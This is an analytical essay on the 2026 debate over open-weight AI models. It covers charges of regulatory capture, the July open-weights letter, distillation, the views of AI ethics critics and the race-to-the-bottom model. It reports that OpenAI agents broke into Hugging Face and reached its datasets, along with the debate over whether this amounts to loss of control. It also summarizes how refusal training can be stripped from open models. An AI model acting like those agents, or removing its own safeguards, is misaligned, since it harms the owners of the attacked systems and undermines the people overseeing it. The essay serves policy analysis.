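Many advocates go further and accuse the closed developers of regulatory capture. David Sacks made the charge most directly in a July 2026 post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). He wrote that the leading closed labs already had a duopoly in model revenue and that they "want the government to eliminate their open source competition".

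Ramaswamy and Perault make a more careful argument, based on what rules do rather than why companies support them. They warn of "bans in disguise", rules that an open developer cannot obey. For example, a law might require developers to revoke a user's license, but open-source licenses are irrevocable. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Ben Brooks, then at the open-model developer Stability AI, likened this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model deployed in the state, wherever its developer was.

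But their own history of the debate is awkward for Sacks. It lists Amodei, who had a closed model to sell, among those who warned against open release after ChatGPT appeared or proposed rules that could have limited it. It also lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had no such model to sell. Blumenthal has also shown concern about concentration by joining other senators in writing to the antitrust agencies about reverse acquihires.

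Two days before the July letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. Both companies stood to gain if officials acted. But companies that sincerely feared those models would have given much the same warnings, so the warnings don't reveal the motive. A particular rule is easier to judge. The questions are whether a developer that has published its weights could comply and, if not, whether the added safety is worth losing that developer.

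### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. It came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Reports soon followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models, though a White House official called one report "baseless speculation". On July 22, nearly 200 start-ups asked the administration not to impose a broad ban. Suhail Doshi, the founder of one, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that the survivors would have to buy from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

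Much larger companies followed two days later with "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Microsoft organized it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X.

The signers start with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, then turn to access, competition and freedom from lock-in. They don't mention China or Moonshot. On safety, they reverse the closed developers' argument, writing that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that reliance on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They add that defenders need models with comparable abilities because attackers use advanced AI.

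They ask policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which leaves open whether a dangerous laboratory result would be enough or someone would have to be harmed first.

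### Learning from a competitor's model

Willison thought the one surprise in the letter was its support for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains a second model to produce similar answers. If the developer also has the stronger model's weights, the second model can learn from the probabilities the stronger model assigned to every possible next word, which carry more information than the chosen word alone. Either way, the second model learns from worked examples and needs far less compute than a model that reaches the same level from scratch. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones.

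The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. The signers defend distillation as "widely used" but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and they want targeted remedies for them.

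They don't answer the hard question of what makes such an effort unlawful. Closed developers commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing one, but breaking a contract is not necessarily theft. Axios reported that advocates also feared a crackdown on distillation could restrict independently developed open models.

Distillation also creates a problem for the open-weights case. Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source software runs on donated labor, whereas training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. He asks who will pay for it. If the allegations about distillation are right, he adds, open models largely rely on work that the closed developers paid for. Some people doubt the recent allegations, because of the timeline and because distillation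 may not be effective enough. If the allegations are right, though, the open models that are meant to hold down closed developers' prices would depend on those developers still earning enough to train the next model.

### Who signed, and when

Published totals for the letter differ because signers kept joining. Nvidia's launch-day copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists the original 25. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reported more than 50 on July 28. Willison counted 235 in an August 2 post that he adapted from a newsletter, so his count may be slightly older than that date. Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated August 3, lists 273. The nearly 200 start-ups signed a separate appeal on July 22, although Y Combinator signed both.

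OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX did not sign the letter on the first day. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, though The Next Web still described OpenAI as absent in August. Elon Musk immediately gave the letter his "full support", according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, but his company SpaceX signed only later. Amazon, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and EleutherAI, a research collective that trains open models, had also signed by August 3, but Anthropic and Apple had not.

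OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret, because the company had been warning against distillation that same week. It does have an open-weight model, and its spokesperson had told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". Signing also required very little of OpenAI, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything and a company can endorse it while keeping its best models closed.

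### What the signers sell

Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, wrote that she was "honestly not buying" what the executives were saying. She pointed out that everyone who opposed a ban on Chinese models had a business interest in preventing one. Nvidia would sell more chips, and Artzi suggests it may also have a defensive motive, because few companies in a market of many small developers could afford to design their own chips. Cloud companies can rent out servers to people running free models, and Replit gets a cheaper input. Forlini thinks OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer, since it had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol that June.

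These companies are less supportive of openness in their own layers. Nvidia doesn't publish its chip designs or much of the software that makes its chips hard to replace, and Microsoft and Amazon don't publish the systems that run their clouds. The signers write that open weights create competition in cloud, chips, applications and services as well as among model developers, but nothing they ask of the government would make it easier for a customer to leave Nvidia or Microsoft. The additional computing they request for start-ups and researchers would probably bring both companies business.

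Mozilla had published the best reply six months earlier. Its essay argues that "openness wins when it becomes the better deal," not when it is more principled than the alternatives. On this view the profit motive is a strength, because a company that makes money from open models will keep paying people to improve them. Linux came to dominate servers partly because companies such as IBM and Intel, which wanted to sell machines, chips and services, paid people to work on it. The list also includes groups with no chips or cloud services to sell, such as Mozilla itself and EleutherAI.

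Still, the objection should change how much weight readers give the signatures. They are not 273 independent judgments, and a company's support may last only as long as its interest does, much as Khan warned. The objection also helps explain why the letter leaves out chips and cloud. It doesn't show that any of the arguments are wrong. The most useful evidence on several of them comes from Anthropic, which stands to lose business to free models. In its reply, Anthropic agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". It disputed the claims about safety, an issue in which both Anthropic and Nvidia have a stake.

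## The AI ethics critics' case

AI ethics critics tend to distrust both sides of the dispute over publishing model weights. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous it is, but both make money when more people use AI. The critics start with the people who have to live with AI's effects, such as a nurse whose shifts are assigned by an app or a household whose electricity bill rises after a data center opens nearby.

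Several of the best-known critics came from the industry. Timnit Gebru co-led a team on AI ethics at Google until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. (Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.) The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", asked whether language models can be too big. It warned about their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from unchecked text, and readers who mistake fluency for understanding. Meredith Whittaker helped organize a 2018 walkout of Google employees, co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs Signal, the messaging app. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead AI Now, both advised the FTC under Khan.

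### Concentration as a cause of harm

The AI Now Institute's *Executive Summary Artificial Power*, which introduces its 2025 report, repeats a claim from 2023 that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power". Antitrust progressives would mostly agree, but they usually describe the harm to rivals and customers, while the ethics critics often worry about people who are neither. For example, a hospital chooses the scheduling software that its nurses have to use. If ten vendors competed for the contract, they would try to please the hospital rather than the nurses.

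The institute's fullest recent statement on the economy is West's (2026) *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, given to the Senate Banking Committee in June. West told the senators that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centers and other capital projects in the first quarter, 71 percent more than a year earlier. The industry now borrows much of its money, some of it through separate legal entities that keep the debt off the companies' books. OpenAI has agreed to deals worth more than $1 trillion, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. If its revenue falls short, it can't pay suppliers that have similar contracts with one another. This arrangement resembles the circular spending that the FTC staff described, on a far larger scale.

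West argues that people who never chose to invest in AI are exposed to the losses. State pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania have invested in a fund that finances a Meta data center in Louisiana. She cites an estimate that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth, though this does not show how likely a crash is. She also thinks the government is rescuing the industry before anything has gone wrong, with federal land for data centers, a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers, and partnerships that open genomic data at national laboratories to commercial use.

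West argues that some of the harm will occur even if the industry succeeds. Wholesale electricity prices near data centers have risen by as much as 267 percent in five years, though wholesale prices make up only part of a household's bill. Employers blamed AI for 55,000 layoffs in 2025, about 5 percent of the year's total, but she notes that they have a reason to blame AI because it makes staff cuts look like investment in technology.

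Her evidence is strongest on spending and political influence, where the size of the companies clearly matters. Company size matters less in many workplaces. Katie Wells, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, studies what she calls "Uber for nursing", in which health care workers become independent contractors, according to the institute's *Press* page. A company doesn't need a frontier model to build such an app, and breaking up Google would do little for those nurses. Concentration causes some of the harms that critics describe, but others come from the imbalance of power between employers and employees.

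### Why critics distrust talk of catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied within days. They agreed with a few of its proposals, such as labeling synthetic media, but thought fear of imaginary future systems was overshadowing real problems, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. The critics have since argued more broadly that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm, makes the products look impressive and makes the people who sell them the natural advisers on regulation.

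The claim about attention is the easiest to test. In May 2026, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to a panel on extinction risk held by Senator Bernie Sanders. They complained that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor only in passing (Bender and Hanna, 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*). Their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objected to the panel's comparison with nuclear weapons. She said that nobody thinks bombs make decisions, but people who fear AI blame the system and forget the people who built it and profit from it.

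Bender pointed to the nine closed-door forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023 as evidence that the subject already gets plenty of attention. One forum dealt entirely with this kind of risk, which left eight for other subjects. Maréchal had also been impressed by a Sanders press conference with union leaders a few weeks earlier, so the senator evidently hadn't dropped labor. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to existential risk distracts the public from immediate harms, in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI as an existential threat made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments can't show how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their money, where attention to one subject more plausibly reduces attention to another.

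Maréchal also spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the fear of extinction, but there is no such consensus. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. Many thought it far less likely, but a large minority put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The claim about flattery is stronger. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes Gebru's complaint that Musk, Altman and Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, called the announcement "a marketing post". The AI Now Institute's *Related Press* page records her objection that the limited release kept independent experts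 from checking the company's claims. Her complaint about the evidence is fair, but a company that had built a dangerous model might well have restricted it in the same way.

Skeptics can also underestimate a product. In May, Bender described AI agents as text generators connected to other software so that they could take "random actions" in the world. Two months later, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached five of the company's datasets. Those actions were not random, and they showed real ability, whatever OpenAI gained from looking powerful.

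In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru tells a story that fits badly with the idea of fear as marketing. In 2015 she asked Musk why he worried about AI more than about climate change, and he answered that climate change wouldn't kill every single human but AI could. This was seven years before ChatGPT, when there was hardly a product to advertise. In the same interview, she says she suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the alarm because they were about to sell shares to the public, and were now using that alarm as an excuse not to sell them. Her suspicion doesn't explain much, since the same motive would account for either decision.

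The critics are most persuasive on who gets to advise governments. Gebru says the warnings carry a coded message that there will be a utopia if "the good guys" control AI and an apocalypse if anyone else does. In late September 2026, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council about the risks of AI. Six days later, Amodei and other executives joined President Trump in signing the voluntary safety standards that Khan dismissed. Schumer's forums had followed a similar pattern, and Kak and West called them a "stalling tactic" that replaced lawmaking with a closed process dominated by industry.

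Executives who warn Washington about a danger are unlikely to propose that courts hold their companies liable for it. Gebru sees avoiding that liability as the purpose of the warnings, and accuses the companies of wanting "self-policing" so that they can escape existing law. Her accusation fits the White House accord well but Amodei's position less well, since he had also asked for mandatory testing and government power to block a model. A critic could still answer that companies have a good chance of passing tests they help write.

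### A warning can be true and still pay

Safety researchers reply that none of this settles whether the warnings are true. A company can profit from people's fear of a real danger. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades and sells no models. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), he grants that there is "a bunch of reason to be cynical" about the chief executives but believes they sincerely fear losing control of the technology.

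Many of the people giving the warning also have less to gain than Amodei does. In a television report carried by TPT, a public station in Minnesota, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar made this point about a researcher who had left Anthropic and so would not necessarily benefit from regulation. Former employees may still own shares, however. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke on the Sanders panel, told Democracy Now! that he and hundreds of others had signed public statements about extinction in 2023. The first danger he listed was mass unemployment, which does not draw attention away from workers.

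A speaker's interests matter more when nobody else can check the facts. Outsiders can examine an argument about how training might go wrong, whoever makes it, but they mostly have to take a company's word that an unreleased model is dangerous or safe. The critics' suspicion of such reports is a good reason to want independent access, which many safety researchers also want.

### After the break-in

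The critics had said there was no actual case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes, and the Hugging Face attack seemed to provide one. Khlaaf, who had once worked at OpenAI and had audited nuclear plants, gave the most detailed response in an interview on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2026). She said OpenAI had trained the agents to attack computer systems, then given them an impossible task in an insecure environment and not monitored them. She saw no need to suppose that the agents had intentions of their own, since developers train agents to collaborate and the agents' messages might echo hacker forums in the training data. She blamed the attack on negligence and thought OpenAI benefited when people described it as machines going rogue.

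The evaluator METR had investigated the attack, and Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote its report, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf objected that METR had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs, and had speculated from too little evidence. She also thought evaluators tend to reach conclusions acceptable to a company when it chooses them and they see only what it provides. Cotra's conclusion was hardly reassuring for OpenAI's customers, but Khlaaf would say it still shifted the blame from the company to the model.

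The two accounts are closer than they sound. Safety researchers who worry about losing control are concerned with systems that pursue the goal they were trained on in ways their developers didn't want and failed to prevent, whether or not those systems are conscious. Khlaaf's version of events is an example of that. She accepted that AI could have "runaway and catastrophic effects", as a badly run reactor can, but said the cause would be negligence rather than intelligence. The two sides still disagree about whether ordinary precautions would be enough. OpenAI admitted that it had skipped basic ones, so this incident can't settle the question. If agents broke out of a properly secured and monitored environment, her explanation would be hard to defend.

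Khlaaf went too far in saying that she had never seen AI companies or safety labs propose regulation on the level of nuclear power. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Amodei had asked for his testing regime three months before she spoke. Her better point was that OpenAI hadn't acted as if it believed its own warnings.

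None of the best-known critics appears to have changed position because of the 2026 incidents. Gebru said in October that claims of existential risk were overblown, and in November that the talk was "the same old, same old, basically, with more money". But opinion shifted among the left-wing magazines that had often published such views. On September 14, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) restated the usual argument in The Intercept. The same day, The Nation published the opposite view. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) told readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Three days later, Jacobin published Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which addressed the charge of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies. Phillips thought the dangers were real and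 wanted organized labor and the state to confront them together.

Some critics had never treated the two concerns as alternatives. The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objects to making superintelligence the center of the debate when capable models already need governing. But its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), published before any of these incidents, says that the group takes long-term risks seriously. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the warnings to challenge the companies. It asks why private firms should have so much power over their products if those products might cause a catastrophe of any kind, an argument critics can make without deciding how likely extinction is.

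### What openness provides, and what it leaves alone

Many critics who distrust closed developers don't embrace open weights either. The best-known account of why is "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters", which David Gray Widder, Whittaker and West published in *Nature* in 2024. They argued that people who thought openness would make AI democratic and people who thought it would make AI dangerous both expected too much of it. In their view, the dispute drew attention away from who owns the resources used to build models.

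Widder, Whittaker and West begin with how loosely companies use the word "open". Meta applied it to its Llama models, which have restrictive licenses. At the other extreme, EleutherAI has published weights, data, code and documentation. The three critics take such fully open systems as the best case and identify three benefits, which they call transparency, reusability and extensibility.

Transparency means that outsiders can inspect a system. A researcher who has the training data can search it for private records or pirated books. But even complete documentation won't show how a model will behave in a particular hospital, and someone who finds a fault can't force the developer or the hospital to act on it.

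Reusability spares people the cost of training a model, as Khan told founders. They still pay for hardware every time the model answers a question, so a popular product needs a data center. Extensibility lets them adapt the model, for instance by training it further on legal documents. The original developer may gain too, because unpaid outsiders test its model and find new uses for it.

Most of what a company needs to build and sell AI remains where it was.

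| Resource | What an open release leaves in place |
| --- | --- |
| Compute | Nvidia's hold on chips, reinforced by CUDA, the proprietary software that most developers use to program them |
| Data | The head start of companies that collect it from billions of users |
| Labor | The workers, often poorly paid, who label examples and rate a model's answers |
| Development tools | The influence of Meta and Google, which created PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two best-known toolkits for building models |
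| Routes to market | The cloud services and popular apps through which most customers get AI |

Labor is what other discussions of openness most often leave out. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for its models. Publishing a model's weights makes the results of such work free to everyone else, but it doesn't raise the workers' pay or require the developer to disclose who they were.

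Open developers can also end up relying on the incumbents to reach customers. The French company Mistral made its name with models that anyone could download, but in February 2024 it agreed to offer its best model through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft took a small stake in the company. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal was not a merger it could review. It reached a similar decision about Amazon and Anthropic, because Anthropic's British revenue was below £70 million and the companies' combined market share was too small. An essay published by the AI Now Institute describes both decisions and argues that regulators who look at today's sales will keep overlooking the source of power in this industry, which is control of chips, computing and data.

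Widder, Whittaker and West reach much the same conclusion as Narechania and Sitaraman, with a similar limit: they argue that openness *alone* won't disperse power, so it could still disperse some. They rely on examples and an analysis of how companies build AI, and don't measure how particular releases affected prices or market shares. They also wrote before Chinese open-weight models came close to the frontier. Those models haven't changed who makes the chips, but they have given customers an alternative to American developers, which is more than a reader of the paper might have expected.

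Unlike the progressives, Whittaker and West ask whether a system should exist at all. A cheaper, more competitive market in workplace surveillance would satisfy many economists, but Whittaker and West would object because it would mean more surveillance.

### What the critics want

AI Now has called its policy program "zero trust" since 2023, when it set out the program with two other advocacy groups. The name comes from the computer security practice of checking every request, even one from inside the network. Under the program, governments would enforce existing laws and ban some uses of AI, including emotion recognition, social scoring and fully automated firing. They would also restrict companies from using personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. For uses that weren't banned, companies would have to show that their systems were safe, so that others would not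 have to prove harm. The program also includes antitrust measures similar to those the progressives propose.

The critics' most common demand is legal accountability. Khlaaf said an independent researcher whose badly contained program attacked other companies would be "in a lot of trouble", and she wanted OpenAI to face the same law. She also wants mandatory audits like those in aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company could not choose its auditor or decide what the auditor saw, and the audit would cover its practices as well as its models. West's requests are more immediate. She wants Congress to relieve the costs households already bear, investigate how the industry finances itself and stop the bailout she thinks has begun.

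The critics put more weight on labor than the other two groups do. AI Now's 2025 report treats worker organizing as a main way to control how employers use AI, partly because a union can negotiate limits in its contract without waiting for Congress. A union can also refuse a scheduling system that no regulator would ban. But most private-sector employees in the United States have no union, and independent contractors, such as the nurses Wells describes, generally have no legal right to bargain collectively.

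Some critics want less large-scale AI. Gebru says the new data centers aren't really necessary. Whittaker and two co-authors argued in 2024 that the industry's pursuit of scale had weak technical grounds and that smaller models often do a job as well. That remains true of many narrow tasks, but it has held up poorly at the frontier, where the most capable models still need enormous amounts of compute. The case for limits doesn't depend on smaller models being as good, since a community can decide that a capable model isn't worth the electricity. At an event that AI Now co-hosted in October 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centers.

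These positions lead the critics to judge safety proposals mainly by who controls them. They reject voluntary standards and tests that companies design for themselves, but they would accept public rules stricter than anything most developers have proposed. They also worry less than the other groups about how such rules would affect competition. Only the richest developers might be able to afford an audit modeled on those in the nuclear industry, a possibility Khlaaf didn't discuss in her interview. Someone who wants fewer harmful systems may not see a rule as a failure if it keeps new companies from building them.

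This makes the critics conditional allies of open-weights advocates. They want outsiders to be able to examine models, and they are suspicious when a closed developer says only it can be trusted with one. Khlaaf also played down the danger of open models with hacking abilities, arguing that an attack like OpenAI's would cost millions of dollars and that governments that can afford it already employ hackers. But she wants developers to stop building such abilities at all, and a ban would apply to open developers too. So would limits on data, since no court could make an open developer delete every copy of a model trained on people's medical records.

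## The case for fewer developers or tighter access

Safety researchers also worry about copies that no court could delete, but they fear much larger harms than the exposure of medical records. If a developer keeps a model closed and it turns out to be harmless, the world loses some time, but the developer can still publish the weights later. If it publishes them at once and the model turns out to help people build weapons, nobody can undo the release. Waiting can therefore make sense even when the bad outcome is fairly unlikely. This is the main argument for tighter access to the most capable models, while the main argument for fewer developers is that developers take less care when they race each other.

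### Weights that nobody can take back

Developers give a chat model most of its knowledge in a long first stage of training, then train it to refuse dangerous requests in a much shorter stage near the end. Anyone with the weights can reverse the later stage with a little more training. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model, using one graphics chip and less than $200. Afterwards it refused only about 1 percent of the harmful requests in two standard tests. A year later, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that retraining wasn't necessary. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in each of 13 open chat models, and when they suppressed it, the models mostly complied.

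People get around the safeguards on closed models too, but the owner can then patch the model, ban the user or shut down the service. The shutdown of Fable 5 was possible only because Anthropic still held the weights, and a government facing a truly dangerous model would want that option.

Testing a model before release doesn't fully solve the problem, because users keep finding ways to extend its abilities by connecting it to new tools or training it further. A year later, it may do things that no tester saw.

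The argument from irreversibility is strongest for the first model that reaches a given level of danger. Once several equally capable models are free to download, keeping another one closed protects very little. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model with a "Critical" rating for hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic thinks that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, a free model with Astra's abilities may follow soon, and restrictions on American developers would mostly delay the spread of those abilities. A delay of a few months could still help the people who have to repair widely used software a lot.

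Developers may also be able to build safeguards that are harder to remove. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere left texts about biological threats out of a model's training data. Extensive further training on such texts restored little of the missing knowledge, although the model could still use the information if someone supplied it. This approach suits biology better than hacking, which depends on ordinary programming skills that developers want their models to have.

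### The record of misuse and defense

Nobody knows how much harm open models have done, partly because nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computers. The best-documented harm involves images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove sexual images of children from the internet, reported that offenders were making such images offline with image generators that anyone could download.

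The evidence on language models is thinner. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware powered by AI. The program used an open-weight model that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier to write its attack scripts as it ran. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built. The prototype showed that such an attack was feasible, but ESET had not caught a criminal carrying one out.

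Closed models have also helped attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a few. Anthropic noticed because the hackers were using its service, and it closed their accounts. If they had run an open model on their own machines, the victims might have been the first to find out. Counting known incidents therefore probably makes open models look safer than they are.

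The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 points the other way. Closed models that OpenAI had failed to contain carried out the attack, and the defenders relied on a Chinese open model. But defenders don't necessarily need open weights. Three days after Fable 5, a closed model, was shut down, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the shutdown, according to The Next Web. In that dispute, Anthropic argued that other models already offered the capability the government was worried about.

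This evidence is too limited to show whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. In 2024, NTIA found the evidence insufficient to justify restrictions and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. The models have since become far more capable, but the public record of how people use them has improved much less.

### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei set out Anthropic's position on July 27, 2026, three days after the open-weights letter. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also argued that such a ban would do little for safety, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses.

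His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little to do with this, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear is cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as their developers intended. He thinks open weights may add to these risks because they are hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw.

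Amodei asked for three measures. First, the US should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop chip smuggling. Second, it should act against industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic bans accounts that it catches distilling its models, but it often catches them late, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety tests before release. Amodei praised industry proposals that would exempt the weaker models of start-ups and universities.

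Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access favors defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He worried that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using common materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even if all went well. This is a reason to doubt that what works in software, where defenders can often issue a patch within days, will work everywhere. Amodei offers an example rather than data, but the signers offer no data either.

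PPC Land, citing Axios, reports that an anonymous source described leading labs "or their allies" coming to the administration every few months with proposals to ban open-source models. The source, as quoted there, doesn't name Anthropic, and Amodei's published proposals stop short of a ban, which is consistent with the denial. But he wants mandatory testing, with the government able to block models that fail, and that could become one of the "bans in disguise" that open-weights advocates fear. A sensible tester would assume that someone will strip the safeguards from an open model, so that model would have to be safe without them. A closed model with identical abilities could pass because its safeguards stay on.

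Amodei could reply that such a result would reflect a real difference in danger. He also wrote that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer. The larger difficulty is that testing has to be global to work, as he accepts. He hopes China will cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too. Until it does, mandatory tests would hold back American open models while people kept downloading Chinese ones.

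### OpenAI before and after it signed

OpenAI has changed its position on open weights more than once. It published no open-weight language model for years after GPT-2. Early in 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", according to Fortune (2025). He promised an open-weight model that March and then delayed it twice. ActuIA, a French site covering AI, reports that he wanted more safety tests when he announced the second delay in July. He pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back after releasing them.

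Before releasing the model in August, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even that version did worse than o3, the company's closed model, and was at most slightly better at biology than open models already available. This test addresses the problem of removable safeguards well, because the researchers tested something close to what an attacker would have. But the result was reassuring because the model was behind the frontier, and the same test on OpenAI's best model might have given the company a reason never to publish its weights.

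By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed "democratization" first among the principles of its policy agenda. In July, two days before the open-weights letter, its spokesperson told Axios that it supported open source within a national framework. The company had not said how the framework would work, except that it should let the government evaluate new models quickly and get the strongest tools to cyber defenders. OpenAI also endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that was weaker than the version Anthropic backed. Anthropic's preferred version would have required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue.

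When the letter came out, Altman said he was "glad to see" the support for open weights, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI soon signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that OpenAI's business, like Anthropic's, still depended on closed models. Since signing, OpenAI does not appear to have explained which capabilities it would consider too dangerous to publish. It did say that Astra needed stronger safeguards before release, and such safeguards are hard to enforce on a model that users run themselves.

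### More rivals, less care

The classic argument for fewer developers comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses its level of caution *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of how careful the losers were.

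Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of caution, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its caution by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than a win by an equally careful rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But its own AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*, since the added danger matters only if it would have won anyway. The teams keep reducing their caution until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that is 1 or more, they choose complete safety. Otherwise,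 the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a caution of 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent, while five teams each choose 1/5 and the risk is 80 percent. The benefit of cutting a corner is the same however many teams there are. But a team with four rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it may never finish.

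Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for *μ* = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
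| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

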